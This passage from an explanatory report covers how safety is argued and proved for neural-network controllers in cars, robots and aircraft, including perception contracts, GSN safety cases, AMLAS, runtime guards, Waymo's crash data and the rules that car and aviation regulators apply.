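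A case where the verdicts agree shows a weakness in the criterion. For the arterial network trained only in clear weather, the average deviation peaked at 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41, and was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the network's failures in fog to this peak, but the car left its lane in full fog, where the average was within the tolerance, so the peak cannot be the cause. Averaging may have hidden the problem, because a long drift to the left on one stretch can cancel a drift to the right on another. The positions are also about 14 metres apart, and a drifting car sees images that are not in the set. The method can find weak spots that a test drive would miss, but passing it does not prove that the car keeps its lane.

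### Bounding the perception error

Engineers can also leave images out of the proof and describe a perception network only by how wrong its estimates can be, a description called a perception contract. The network can then be any size. In the lane example, an estimate that is off by at most 0.2 metres acts like the earlier disturbance of up to 0.1 metres, so the car ends up within about 0.2 metres of the centre.

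The guarantee is certain if the contract holds, but the contract comes from data. Researchers have used contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane, but they can check only empirically that the real perception system satisfies them (*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, 2026). The contract learned in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) takes the system's estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability, so its guarantee is statistical. In the paper's experiments, a quadcopter landed safely on its pad when its controller used these sets and failed without them.

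Conformal prediction can calculate such a probability. Suppose engineers record 99 runs and note the largest perception error in each. If a new run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. There is therefore at least a 95% probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. A reachability tool can use that value as the limit on the error.

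Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calculate separate limits on perception error for different regions of the state space, because perception is harder in some regions than in others. In one example, they showed with 95% confidence that a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner with a laser scanner (LiDAR) stays about 21 centimetres from the walls for five seconds. In another, a car that must climb a hill estimates its position from images, and the regional limits made the computed sets 21% smaller than limits that depend only on time.

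With a 95% guarantee, one run in 20 may still exceed the error limits, although not every such run ends in a crash. Reducing this to one in a million with the basic method takes at least 999,999 recorded runs, much as demonstrating a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of test miles. The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change, for instance if all the recorded runs took place in dry weather and it starts to snow.

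Lin and colleagues used Hamilton-Jacobi analysis for the rover and the taxiing aircraft. This method assumes a fixed error limit and computes the worst case on a grid of states. Apart from the grid's approximation error, the result is certain as long as the real errors stay within the limit. For the aircraft, the analysis covers 20 seconds, and the limits contain 99.68% of the errors in individual test images. If the controller used one image per second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the limits. With slightly wider limits, covering 99.7% of the errors, the original steering rule was no longer safe, but Lin and colleagues found other settings of the rule that were.

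### Very large models

Many new robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) consider these models far too large for existing verifiers, so they verify only a small network that makes the final choice of action. The large model condenses the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 neurons, takes these numbers and simple safety measurements, such as 11 distances from a LiDAR scanner, as input.

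The property forbids certain actions in certain situations, such as driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead. It must hold for every list of numbers the large model could supply, so a misread image cannot cause a forbidden action. The verifier works by sampling, so the guarantee is probabilistic. With a chosen probability, at most a small fraction of the inputs it marks as safe are unsafe. A runtime monitor checks the action for inputs not marked as safe. Corsi and colleagues observed no violations in simulation and transferred one of the controllers to a physical robot.

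This division works for hazards that a simple sensor can measure. A LiDAR scan gives the distance to a lorry but not the colour of a traffic light, which a driving network would still have to get from the camera.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, an August 2026 survey, finds that most public papers on end-to-end driving report better test results rather than formal guarantees. As of December 2026, no published proof, certain or statistical, covers the driving network of any car on sale or any robotaxi. Bound propagation needs a network's weights, so only the developer, or an assessor the developer shares them with, could attempt a proof this way.

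## How is a safety case for a learned controller argued?

Developers who put an unproved network on the road still have to argue that the car is safe. Even a proved network needs an argument about the sensors, brakes and computer around it. Many engineers draw this argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six elements:

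- A goal is a claim, written as a sentence that can be true or false.
- A strategy explains how several sub-claims support the claim above them.
- A solution is a reference to a piece of evidence.
- A context states the conditions under which a claim should hold.
- An assumption is a statement that the authors deliberately leave without support.
- A justification explains why a claim or strategy is acceptable.

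Arrows lead from each goal down to whatever supports it, and the diagram must not contain loops, so no goal can support itself. A hollow diamond marks a goal that still needs an argument.

### A case for the distance-keeping car

Suppose the top goal is "the controller causes no collision within the stated operating conditions". The context defines those conditions as dry motorways, daylight and closing speeds up to 40 m/s. The strategy is to follow the controller from its specification to its use on the road, which gives five sub-claims. The last column shows what a closed-loop proof like those of Teuber and colleagues, which combines a proof about the physics with a check of the network, contributes.

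| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the closed-loop proof contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements: a car whose commands stay within the control envelope does not cause a collision | proof about the equations of motion, brake tests, traffic recordings | proves it for the equations, not for the real car |
| Data: the training and test data cover the operating conditions | coverage statistics, checks of the recordings | nothing |
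| Trained network: every command lies within the envelope | verifier's result, checked by a second program | settles it |
| Deployed program: the onboard computer issues the same commands, up to a stated error and on time | limit on rounding errors, timing tests | covers the error only if the proof allows for it |
| Use on the road: the radar and brakes work as assumed, and the car notices when it starts to rain | sensor tests, monitoring, incident records | nothing |

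The proof does not support the claim about the data, but it makes that claim less important, because a network that is safe in every state is safe however the developers trained it. This applies to a network whose inputs are a gap and a speed. For a camera network, nobody can define the full set of images, so the argument has to rely much more on the data.

The unbounded proof assumes that the car ahead drives at constant speed forever, which is false on any motorway. If an engineer entered this in the diagram as an assumption, the argument would still look complete. A goal such as "no car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s²" should replace it, which needs traffic recordings as evidence and a new proof that allows for such braking. GSN makes gaps like this one easier to find, but SCSC warns that using it does not establish that an argument is true.

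### From causes of failure to stages of development

An early proposal for learned driving functions splits the argument by causes of failure. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, consider a camera network that detects objects for a self-driving car. Their top goal is that the remaining risk from "functional insufficiencies" is acceptable. These are failures that occur although nothing is broken, because the network is not good enough for the situation. Five sub-goals rule out the main causes:

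- The training data reflect the environment.
- The network still works when the environment changes.
- It behaves consistently across similar critical situations.
- It works as well on the car's computer as on the one used for training.
- It tolerates changes to the rest of the vehicle, such as a different camera lens.

Formal verification plays little part in this argument because Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann thought it would be hard to apply to neural networks. They expected carmakers to begin with narrow detection tasks whose results a second channel could check. An end-to-end network has requirements as broad as "avoid collisions with other vehicles", which are hard to make measurable. Several carmakers have since put end-to-end networks on the road.

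An argument over causes is only as good as its list of causes. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, follow the development process instead. AMLAS, from the University of York, provides a GSN template for each of six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers work out from the vehicle's hazards what the network has to do, such as detecting pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. If a component without machine learning provides a backup, they may demand less of the network.
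2. **Requirements.** They translate this task into something they can measure on the network. For example, the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary.
3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a network that reads 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion give 16,856 combinations to check for gaps. Separate verification data, chosen to make the network fail, stay hidden from its developers.
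4. **Learning.** The developers record why they chose a type of network and its settings, and test the candidates on data they did not use for training.
5. **Verification.** Engineers who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement by testing, formal proof or both.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the network in the complete system, monitor whether their assumptions hold in use, and plan a safe response to the errors they expect. They repeat this stage for every update.

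A proof is used at the verification stage and needs two supporting arguments, one that the formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement and one that the mathematical model matches the real network and its surroundings. AMLAS includes a claim that the model matches but does not develop it, although rounding errors or wrong equations of motion can make the claim false. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that a proof of robustness to small pixel changes is little evidence of how a network will perform in rain.

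AMLAS mainly covers networks trained on labelled examples before use. It therefore fits DAVE-2 or the ACAS Xu networks better than a controller trained by trial and error, though Hawkins and colleagues expect its guidance on requirements and data to be useful for such controllers too.

### A published case for pedestrian braking

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. They published the whole safety case along with the software. SMIRK works as follows:

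1. A radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. A "safety cage" rejects the detection if the image is unlike the training data or the detection is physically implausible.
4. If the detection passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The operating conditions are deliberately easy: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 documents and other artefacts that AMLAS requires.

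SMIRK can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. On fresh test images, the network alone produced false detections in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, twice the permitted rate. The safety cage reduced this to 0.015%. But it also rejected real pedestrians, so the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the permitted 7%.

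The team then ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. In all 25, SMIRK braked as soon as the radar raised the alarm, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. Both runs counted as passes because the test required SMIRK only to start braking. In one of them, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s before impact. Braking at 8 m/s² from the start would have cut its speed to about 3.4 m/s, so either the alarm or the brakes probably acted late. A safety case can therefore meet its stated requirements without explaining a collision.

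The simulator also limits the evidence on ghost braking. Its roads contain only objects that programmers add, so Borg and colleagues could test only a few simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids. Real roads have plastic bags, shadows and pictures of people on the backs of buses.

Borg and colleagues relied on tests because they considered testing much more mature than formal verification for this type of network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables, whose safety case relies more on proofs. Its developers drew the argument in GSN and verified the networks that interpret sonar images and parts of the closed loop. They added runtime monitors because currents and poor visibility make the environment hard to model.

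### A small guard for a large network

If a small component can block every dangerous command, developers can base the safety case on a proof of that component and leave the network unverified, even if it has ten billion parameters.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. It combines an unverified complex controller, a verified simple controller, and a switch between them. The switch lets the complex controller act only if the simple one could still prevent an accident afterwards.

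At a gap of 101 metres and a closing speed of 40 m/s, the one-neuron network from the first section would not brake in time. The switch calculates that the gap would be shorter than the braking distance one control period later, so it hands over to the simple controller. That controller brakes fully and brings the closing speed to zero with 1 metre to spare. The switch's calculation would be just as short for a much larger network.

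A shield replaces individual actions instead of handing over control. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for systems with a finite number of states. Before operation, a program marks the collision states and works backwards from them, much as in the taxiing proof, marking every state in which every available action may lead to a marked state. During operation, the shield replaces any action that may lead to a marked state. It can also protect a controller that is still learning by trial and error. Like other methods that list states, shielding works only for plants with few variables.

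A barrier-function filter works with continuous commands and changes them as little as possible. For the car, the barrier function S is again the gap minus the braking distance, or d − c²/(2B), where c is the closing speed and B the hardest braking. If the car ahead holds its speed and the follower accelerates at a, S changes at a rate of −c(1 + a/B). Suppose S may fall by at most 20% of its value per second. The filter then allows only

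a ≤ B(0.2·S/c − 1).

With B = 8 m/s², it has this effect on the one-neuron network:

| Gap | Closing speed | Network's command | Highest command allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10 m/s | 0 | −1.0 m/s² | brakes gently |
| 30 m | 10 m/s | −5.0 m/s² | −4.2 m/s² | command unchanged |
| 101 m | 40 m/s | 0 | −7.96 m/s² | brakes almost fully |

The formula assumes continuous control, so a real filter needs a small extra margin for the time between commands.

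These examples still assume that the car ahead keeps its speed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, drops that assumption. Its minimum distance behind another car is

d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b₁) − w²/(2b₂),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the follower's speed and w the leader's, ρ is the follower's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The follower guarantees to brake at b₁ or harder, and the leader brakes at b₂ at most. The first three terms give the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last gives the leader's shortest stopping distance.

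Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b₁ is 6 m/s² and b₂ is 8 m/s². Then

d_min = 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3 ≈ 39 metres.

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the follower must brake at b₁ or harder after the response time. RSS has similar rules for cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. A car that obeys them can still be in a crash, for instance if somebody hits it from behind, but it is not responsible under RSS. This gives the word "causes" in the top goal a precise meaning.

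A guard also simplifies the safety case. Engineers have to show that the guard blocks every command outside the envelope, rather than that the trained network never issues one. They can then retrain the network without repeating that proof.

### How the guard can fail

The guard often depends on the same sensors as the network. SMIRK's safety cage, for example, shares its camera with the network it checks. Suppose a network issues a dangerous command in one of 10,000 critical situations, and the guard fails to block one in 1,000 such commands. If these failures are independent, they happen together in one of 10 million critical situations. But if a tenth of the network's failures occur because the radar misses the car ahead, and the guard uses the same radar, both fail in about one of 100,000 critical situations, roughly 100 times as often.

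A guard can also act too late. If the switch in the Simplex example checked only the present gap, it would not act at 101 metres, because the braking distance is 100 metres. A tenth of a second later the gap would be 97 metres, and even with full braking the car would hit the obstacle at 6.9 m/s, or 25 km/h. The impact is worse if the guard's braking model is wrong. If a wet road halves the braking to 4 m/s², a car that starts to brake at 101 metres hits the obstacle at 28 m/s. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence for the guard's assumptions about brakes, tyres and weather.

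Cautious settings create other hazards. If the follower in the RSS example can guarantee only 4 m/s² of braking, the minimum distance rises from 39 to 79 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers will keep moving into that gap, and the car will have to brake each time. Borg and colleagues rate sudden unnecessary braking as potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. Their safety cage reduced that hazard but made SMIRK miss 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Designers therefore need to check how a guard against one hazard affects the others.

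Some machines also lack a simple safe action. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and its fallback controller may be nearly as hard to verify as the original. The guard may not be small either. Waymo's validation layer, for example, contains learned components.

### Can a safety case be trusted?

Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, since the people who write them usually want the system approved and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) address this by making doubts part of the case. They call a reason for doubt a defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not adequately support the claim, for example because engineers verified an older version of the network. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test car that failed to brake. Whoever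 writes the case must resolve each defeater, or change the system or the argument. They may accept minor remaining doubts, but must record why.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step to be deductive, so that the sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. The car's argument would then need a further claim that its five sub-claims cover every way the controller can cause a collision. The possibility that an attacker alters the weights after delivery would be a defeater if all the evidence about the deployed program dates from before delivery. To find more such gaps, a second team can write a countercase, which argues that the car is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

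Evidence must also distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is

[P(e|c) − P(e|not c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|not c)],

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true. Suppose the evidence is 1,000 simulated drives without a collision. A safe controller always produces this result, but one that crashes in one drive out of 10,000 also produces it 90% of the time. The measure is only 0.05, so the simulations hardly count. For a proof from a verifier that would wrongly approve an unsafe controller 1% of the time, it is 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough judgements such as "high" or "low" over numbers like these.

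Recording defeaters helps only if somebody finds them. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, note that the search for defeaters has no standard structure, and sort those from real cases into seven categories. *Defeater Cards* (2026) continues this work on describing and managing them. Reviewers can use such lists to check for known mistakes, but are less likely to find one specific to a new kind of controller this way.

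Another criticism is that nobody can calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for doing so and got implausible results from all of them by slightly changing the inventors' own examples.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the calculation is simple if every step is deductive and the claims are independent, because the confidence levels can then be multiplied. If engineers are 80% confident in the car's claim about use on the road and 99% confident in each of the other four, their confidence in the top goal is 77%. A perfect proof about the trained network would raise it only to 78%, so better evidence about the radar and the weather would help far more. But the 80% is a judgement, and the claims may not be independent. A later paper on the same framework, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance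 Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), holds that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement, and instead uses a reasoning program to analyse the content of the argument.

Engineers also tend to write the argument after they have designed the system. If they then find a fault, rewording the argument is easier than changing the system. AMLAS therefore runs alongside development, and engineers can return to earlier stages because of what they find in later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting with an incomplete case and marking each gap with an unsupported claim. Borg and colleagues built a prototype of SMIRK first and applied AMLAS afterwards. They found that the prototype sped up the safety work, but they also say that safety can rarely be added to a complex system afterwards.

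Burton writes in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that a perfect safety argument is never possible at design time, so developers need to monitor the system in use. Monitoring can reveal both weaknesses in the network and wrong assumptions about its environment. Suppose recordings from the fleet show that cars ahead sometimes brake at 9 m/s² rather than 8. The goal about the car ahead is then false, the minimum distance in the RSS example rises from 39 to 45 metres, and engineers have to revise the guard and its proof.

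## What safety cases have car and aircraft developers made, and what do regulators accept?

Automated-driving companies support their top safety claim mainly with tests, simulation and evidence about their working processes, rather than with proofs. They differ in how much of their safety case an outsider can check.

### What the driving companies have disclosed

Waymo has published the most about its safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top goal. This goal allows some crashes, so Waymo has to define how much risk is reasonable. Waymo (2023) sorts hazards into three categories: the vehicle's architecture (such as a failed sensor), its driving behaviour (such as a dangerous turn when every part is working), and the daily operation of the service.

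Waymo evaluates every new software version against acceptance criteria before release. Waymo (2025) describes twelve such criteria and concedes that the industry has no agreed way to build the case for deployment. Part of the evidence comes from simulated conflicts, in which the software must compare well with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. In reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

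Waymo's description of the safety case lists an explanation of the system, the methods and metrics used to validate it, and the test results, but no proof about a network.

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, published its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle drives proficiently, stays safe when parts fail, improves continuously, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy company. Much of the argument therefore depends on redundant hardware and company process. The public version omits the evidence, so outsiders can only check the argument's structure for gaps. Aurora calls its design "Verifiable AI", meaning that engineers can hold the learned planner to explicit rules, such as giving way to emergency vehicles. These rules resemble the guards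 in the previous section and are not a proof about the network's weights.

Tesla's public evidence consists mainly of mileage and crash figures. A human supervisor was in the car for most of those miles, so the figures measure how safely the person and the network drive together. If the supervisor prevents nine out of ten crashes, the network would crash ten times as often alone.

Wayve has published research on GAIA, a model that generates artificial driving video. Developers can use it to produce rare situations for training and simulated tests. Wayve's London rides have a safety driver, so its public record, like most of Tesla's, does not yet show how the network performs without human supervision.

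### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the only one of these companies with enough driverless miles to test the road-data argument properly. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with human drivers' crashes in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
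| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

(The counts in the first two rows follow from the published percentages and differences.)

Rear-end crashes, the type the car-following proofs address, fell the least and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. The figures don't show how often the Waymo car was in front.

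Among other adjustments to the human benchmark, Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because about 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles is 82% lower than the adjusted human rate of 3.77, and would still be 74% lower than the unadjusted rate of about 2.6. Crashes in which an airbag deployed need no such adjustment, and Waymo's rate for these is also 82% lower than the human rate.

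Waymo also weights the human rate toward the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. This adjustment matters more, because the human benchmark varies widely by location. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. The published comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, although nights are more dangerous. A separate study summarised by Waymo (2026) did adjust for it, and placed 53% of the avoided crashes between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

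An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, supports the main result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The reduction was 68% for all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them. The sample was only 64 crashes, and researchers had to judge from written descriptions which ones a person would have reported. They could not repeat the calculation for other companies, because federal rules require developers to report crashes but not miles driven.

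Waymo's record of 271 million miles is still too short to compare deaths reliably. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries.

### Why California closed the freeways anyway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with construction workers and equipment, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

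Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the problem recurred. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that this time the company paused driverless freeway rides in every market. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a statistical result. It also counts only crashes, and none occurred at the construction site. Even on city streets, these incidents would hardly have changed the total. If one incursion in 50 ended in an injury, ten incursions would add an average of 0.2 injury crashes to the 182 on record.

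The crash record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have caused or suffered far fewer injuries on city streets than human drivers would have. But it is an average over many places and software versions, so it does not measure the risk to a road worker in a closed lane. The incursions are evidence that the cars fail repeatedly in one recognisable situation, and that the first correction did not work.

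Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Waymo uses the safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and the crash record as a check afterwards. The incursions are therefore also evidence about the safety case. The people who wrote it approved freeway driving, and later the correction, and the cars still entered closed lanes.

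A proof would have had the same problem as a proof about pedestrians, because nobody can specify every image that shows a construction closure. If road authorities published closures as map coordinates, "never enter a closed lane" would become a geometric condition that a small guard could enforce, but the guard would protect only workers whose closure was in the database.

The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action.

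### Rules for cars

Most rules for automated cars leave the type of evidence to the developer.

| Document | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | voluntary American standard, first published in 2020 | a complete safety case for an autonomous product |
| ISO 21448 | international standard, 2022 | analysis and reduction of hazards that arise without a fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | specification that precedes a full standard, 2024 | safety measures for AI components in road vehicles |
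| UN regulation on automated driving systems | draft agreed in January 2026 and sent for a vote in June | safety case, audit of the manufacturer, tests, monitoring in use |
| Automated Vehicles Act (Britain) | law since 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 | safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers |
| California's revised regulations | approved in April 2026 | test miles in stages before deployment |

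UL 4600 lists many hazards and questions that the safety case has to address, but it sets no pass mark and requires no particular method. A developer may submit a proof as evidence for a claim but does not have to.

ISO 21448 concerns what Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann called functional insufficiencies. Engineers divide situations into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They analyse and correct the known hazardous ones, and test to find unknown ones. A construction closure that the car misreads would move from the unknown hazardous group to the known hazardous group after the first incident.

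Newer documents on AI give more weight to formal methods. Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469 recommend formal methods and formal verification for high-risk systems. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 5469 covers AI in safety functions generally. Because these are only recommendations, a developer whose network is too large for a verifier can use other evidence and still follow the documents.

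They also describe how to arrive at a property worth proving, according to Fink and colleagues:

1. A safety engineer derives a general requirement from a risk analysis.
2. A control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, such as a temperature range.
3. A specialist in formal methods translates the limit into a formula that a verifier accepts.

The team usually has to go through these steps several times, because people from the three fields use the same words differently.

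The UN draft would legally require a safety case in countries that approve vehicles before sale. Authorities would examine the safety case, audit the manufacturer's safety management and run their own tests on tracks and roads. The US federal government does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet the vehicle standards, and the regulator can demand crash reports and recalls afterwards.

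California requires a permit, and regulations its DMV approved on 28 April 2026 require 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. By the 3/r rule, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that the crash rate is below 6,000 per 100 million miles, about 32 times the rate of reported crashes among human drivers. The required miles can reveal an obviously bad system but can't establish that a car is as safe as a human driver.

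That claim needs other evidence. California's draft regulations of December 2025 required manufacturers to submit a safety case, which the DMV could show to outside experts, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The draft also replaced yearly reports on how often the automation disengaged with reports of driving system failures, due monthly during driverless testing and quarterly after deployment. The failure reports should be more informative, because disengagements, like Tesla's critical interventions, depend partly on the supervising driver.

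### Aviation starts with the component

Aviation authorities ask for evidence about the software itself. On a large airliner, the target for a system whose failure would be catastrophic is less than one such failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this from flight experience would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

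Aviation authorities accept evidence about how engineers developed and checked the software. Under the standard DO-178C, engineers trace every requirement to code and every piece of code to a requirement, and they measure which parts of the code the tests have exercised. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some of the tests. It was published before aviation had rules for machine learning.

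The usual checks work poorly on neural networks. A network's program is a short loop of multiplications and additions with a ReLU, so a couple of inputs can exercise every line while revealing almost nothing about what the weights do. Individual weights also don't correspond to particular requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance", a set of activities meant to find and correct errors in the data and training. The second issue of its concept paper, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. Engineers define the operating conditions, check that the data cover them, record how they trained the network, and verify the trained model. They then convert the model into the program for the onboard computer, a step that includes any pruning and quantization, and verify that program too. EASA treats formal methods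 as one possible way to show that a model is stable and robust, alongside tests and statistical analysis. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn the guidance into formal specifications.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. A system that has finished learning stays fixed, so a proof or test result about it remains valid until the next update. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and move to more critical ones as experience grows. The roadmap sets out principles and leaves the detailed methods to later work and industry standards.

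ARP6983, called ED-324 in Europe, is a joint standards project of SAE and EUROCAE. It is meant to give developers a common process for aircraft products that contain machine learning, much as DO-178C does for ordinary software. It focuses on models that engineers train before use and then freeze.

### A network that predicts wear

EASA and Collins Aerospace, a manufacturer of aircraft systems, tried formal methods on a realistic example in the *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA) project and published their report in 2023. The example was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from a series of sensor measurements. Maintenance staff can use the estimate to replace the part when it is worn instead of at fixed intervals. An estimate that is too high could leave a failing part in service.

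It is a convolutional network, but its inputs are physical measurements over time. Engineers therefore know what some of the numbers ought to do, as they do not for the pixels of a camera image. Collins also submitted such networks to the 2022 verification competition, with three types of property:

- **Robustness:** if between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by a set percentage, from 5% to 40%, the estimate changes only within a permitted range.
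- **Monotonicity:** if measurements shift by 5% to 20% in the direction of more wear, the estimate must not move in the wrong direction.
- **Expected range:** if the inputs lie within given ranges, the estimate does too.

A toy version shows why robustness alone is not enough. Let v be a vibration reading that rises with wear, and suppose a network estimates the remaining life in hours as

L = 400 − 100 ReLU(v − 1) + 150 ReLU(v − 3).

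At v = 3 the estimate is 200 hours. If v changes by up to 10%, the estimate stays between 200 and 230 hours, which satisfies a robustness property with a tolerance of 40 hours. But at v = 3.3 the estimate is 215 hours. The network predicts a longer life for a bearing that vibrates more, which violates the monotonicity property. Tests might miss this if the data include few badly worn bearings, whereas a verifier checks the whole interval.

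ForMuLA found that formal methods can provide evidence for several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, particularly the stability and robustness of the trained model. The number of inputs and the size of the network still limit what a tool can prove, and engineers must understand the machine to choose useful properties. The robustness and monotonicity properties apply around individual recorded points, so they do not cover every possible history of a bearing. The network only advises maintenance staff, so ForMuLA did not test whether formal methods can support a safety case for a network that flies an aircraft.

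### No provision in the process industry

Chemical plants and similar installations often have a safety instrumented system, a separate system that brings the plant to a safe state if, for example, the pressure rises too high. Fink and colleagues note that the standard for these systems, IEC 61511, does not cover neural networks, so it has no rules for showing that a network is acceptable in this role. A network could still do the ordinary control while conventional logic handles the emergency shutdown.

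CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring proofs for its industrial controllers. One network regulates a cooling tower, and engineers wanted to know whether its fans could run in a certain speed range. They gave the verifier the claim that no input produces a speed in that range. A counterexample is an input that does produce such a speed, so in this case it is the desired result.

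### Why the two sectors ask for different evidence

Car and aircraft safety cases differ partly because aviation tolerates far less failure. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths in 10 million hours. Aviation's target for a single catastrophic failure is about 270 times stricter. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is why a self-driving car company can hope to collect meaningful operating data and an aircraft manufacturer cannot. Cars also have many minor crashes to count, and they can usually stop when something goes wrong.

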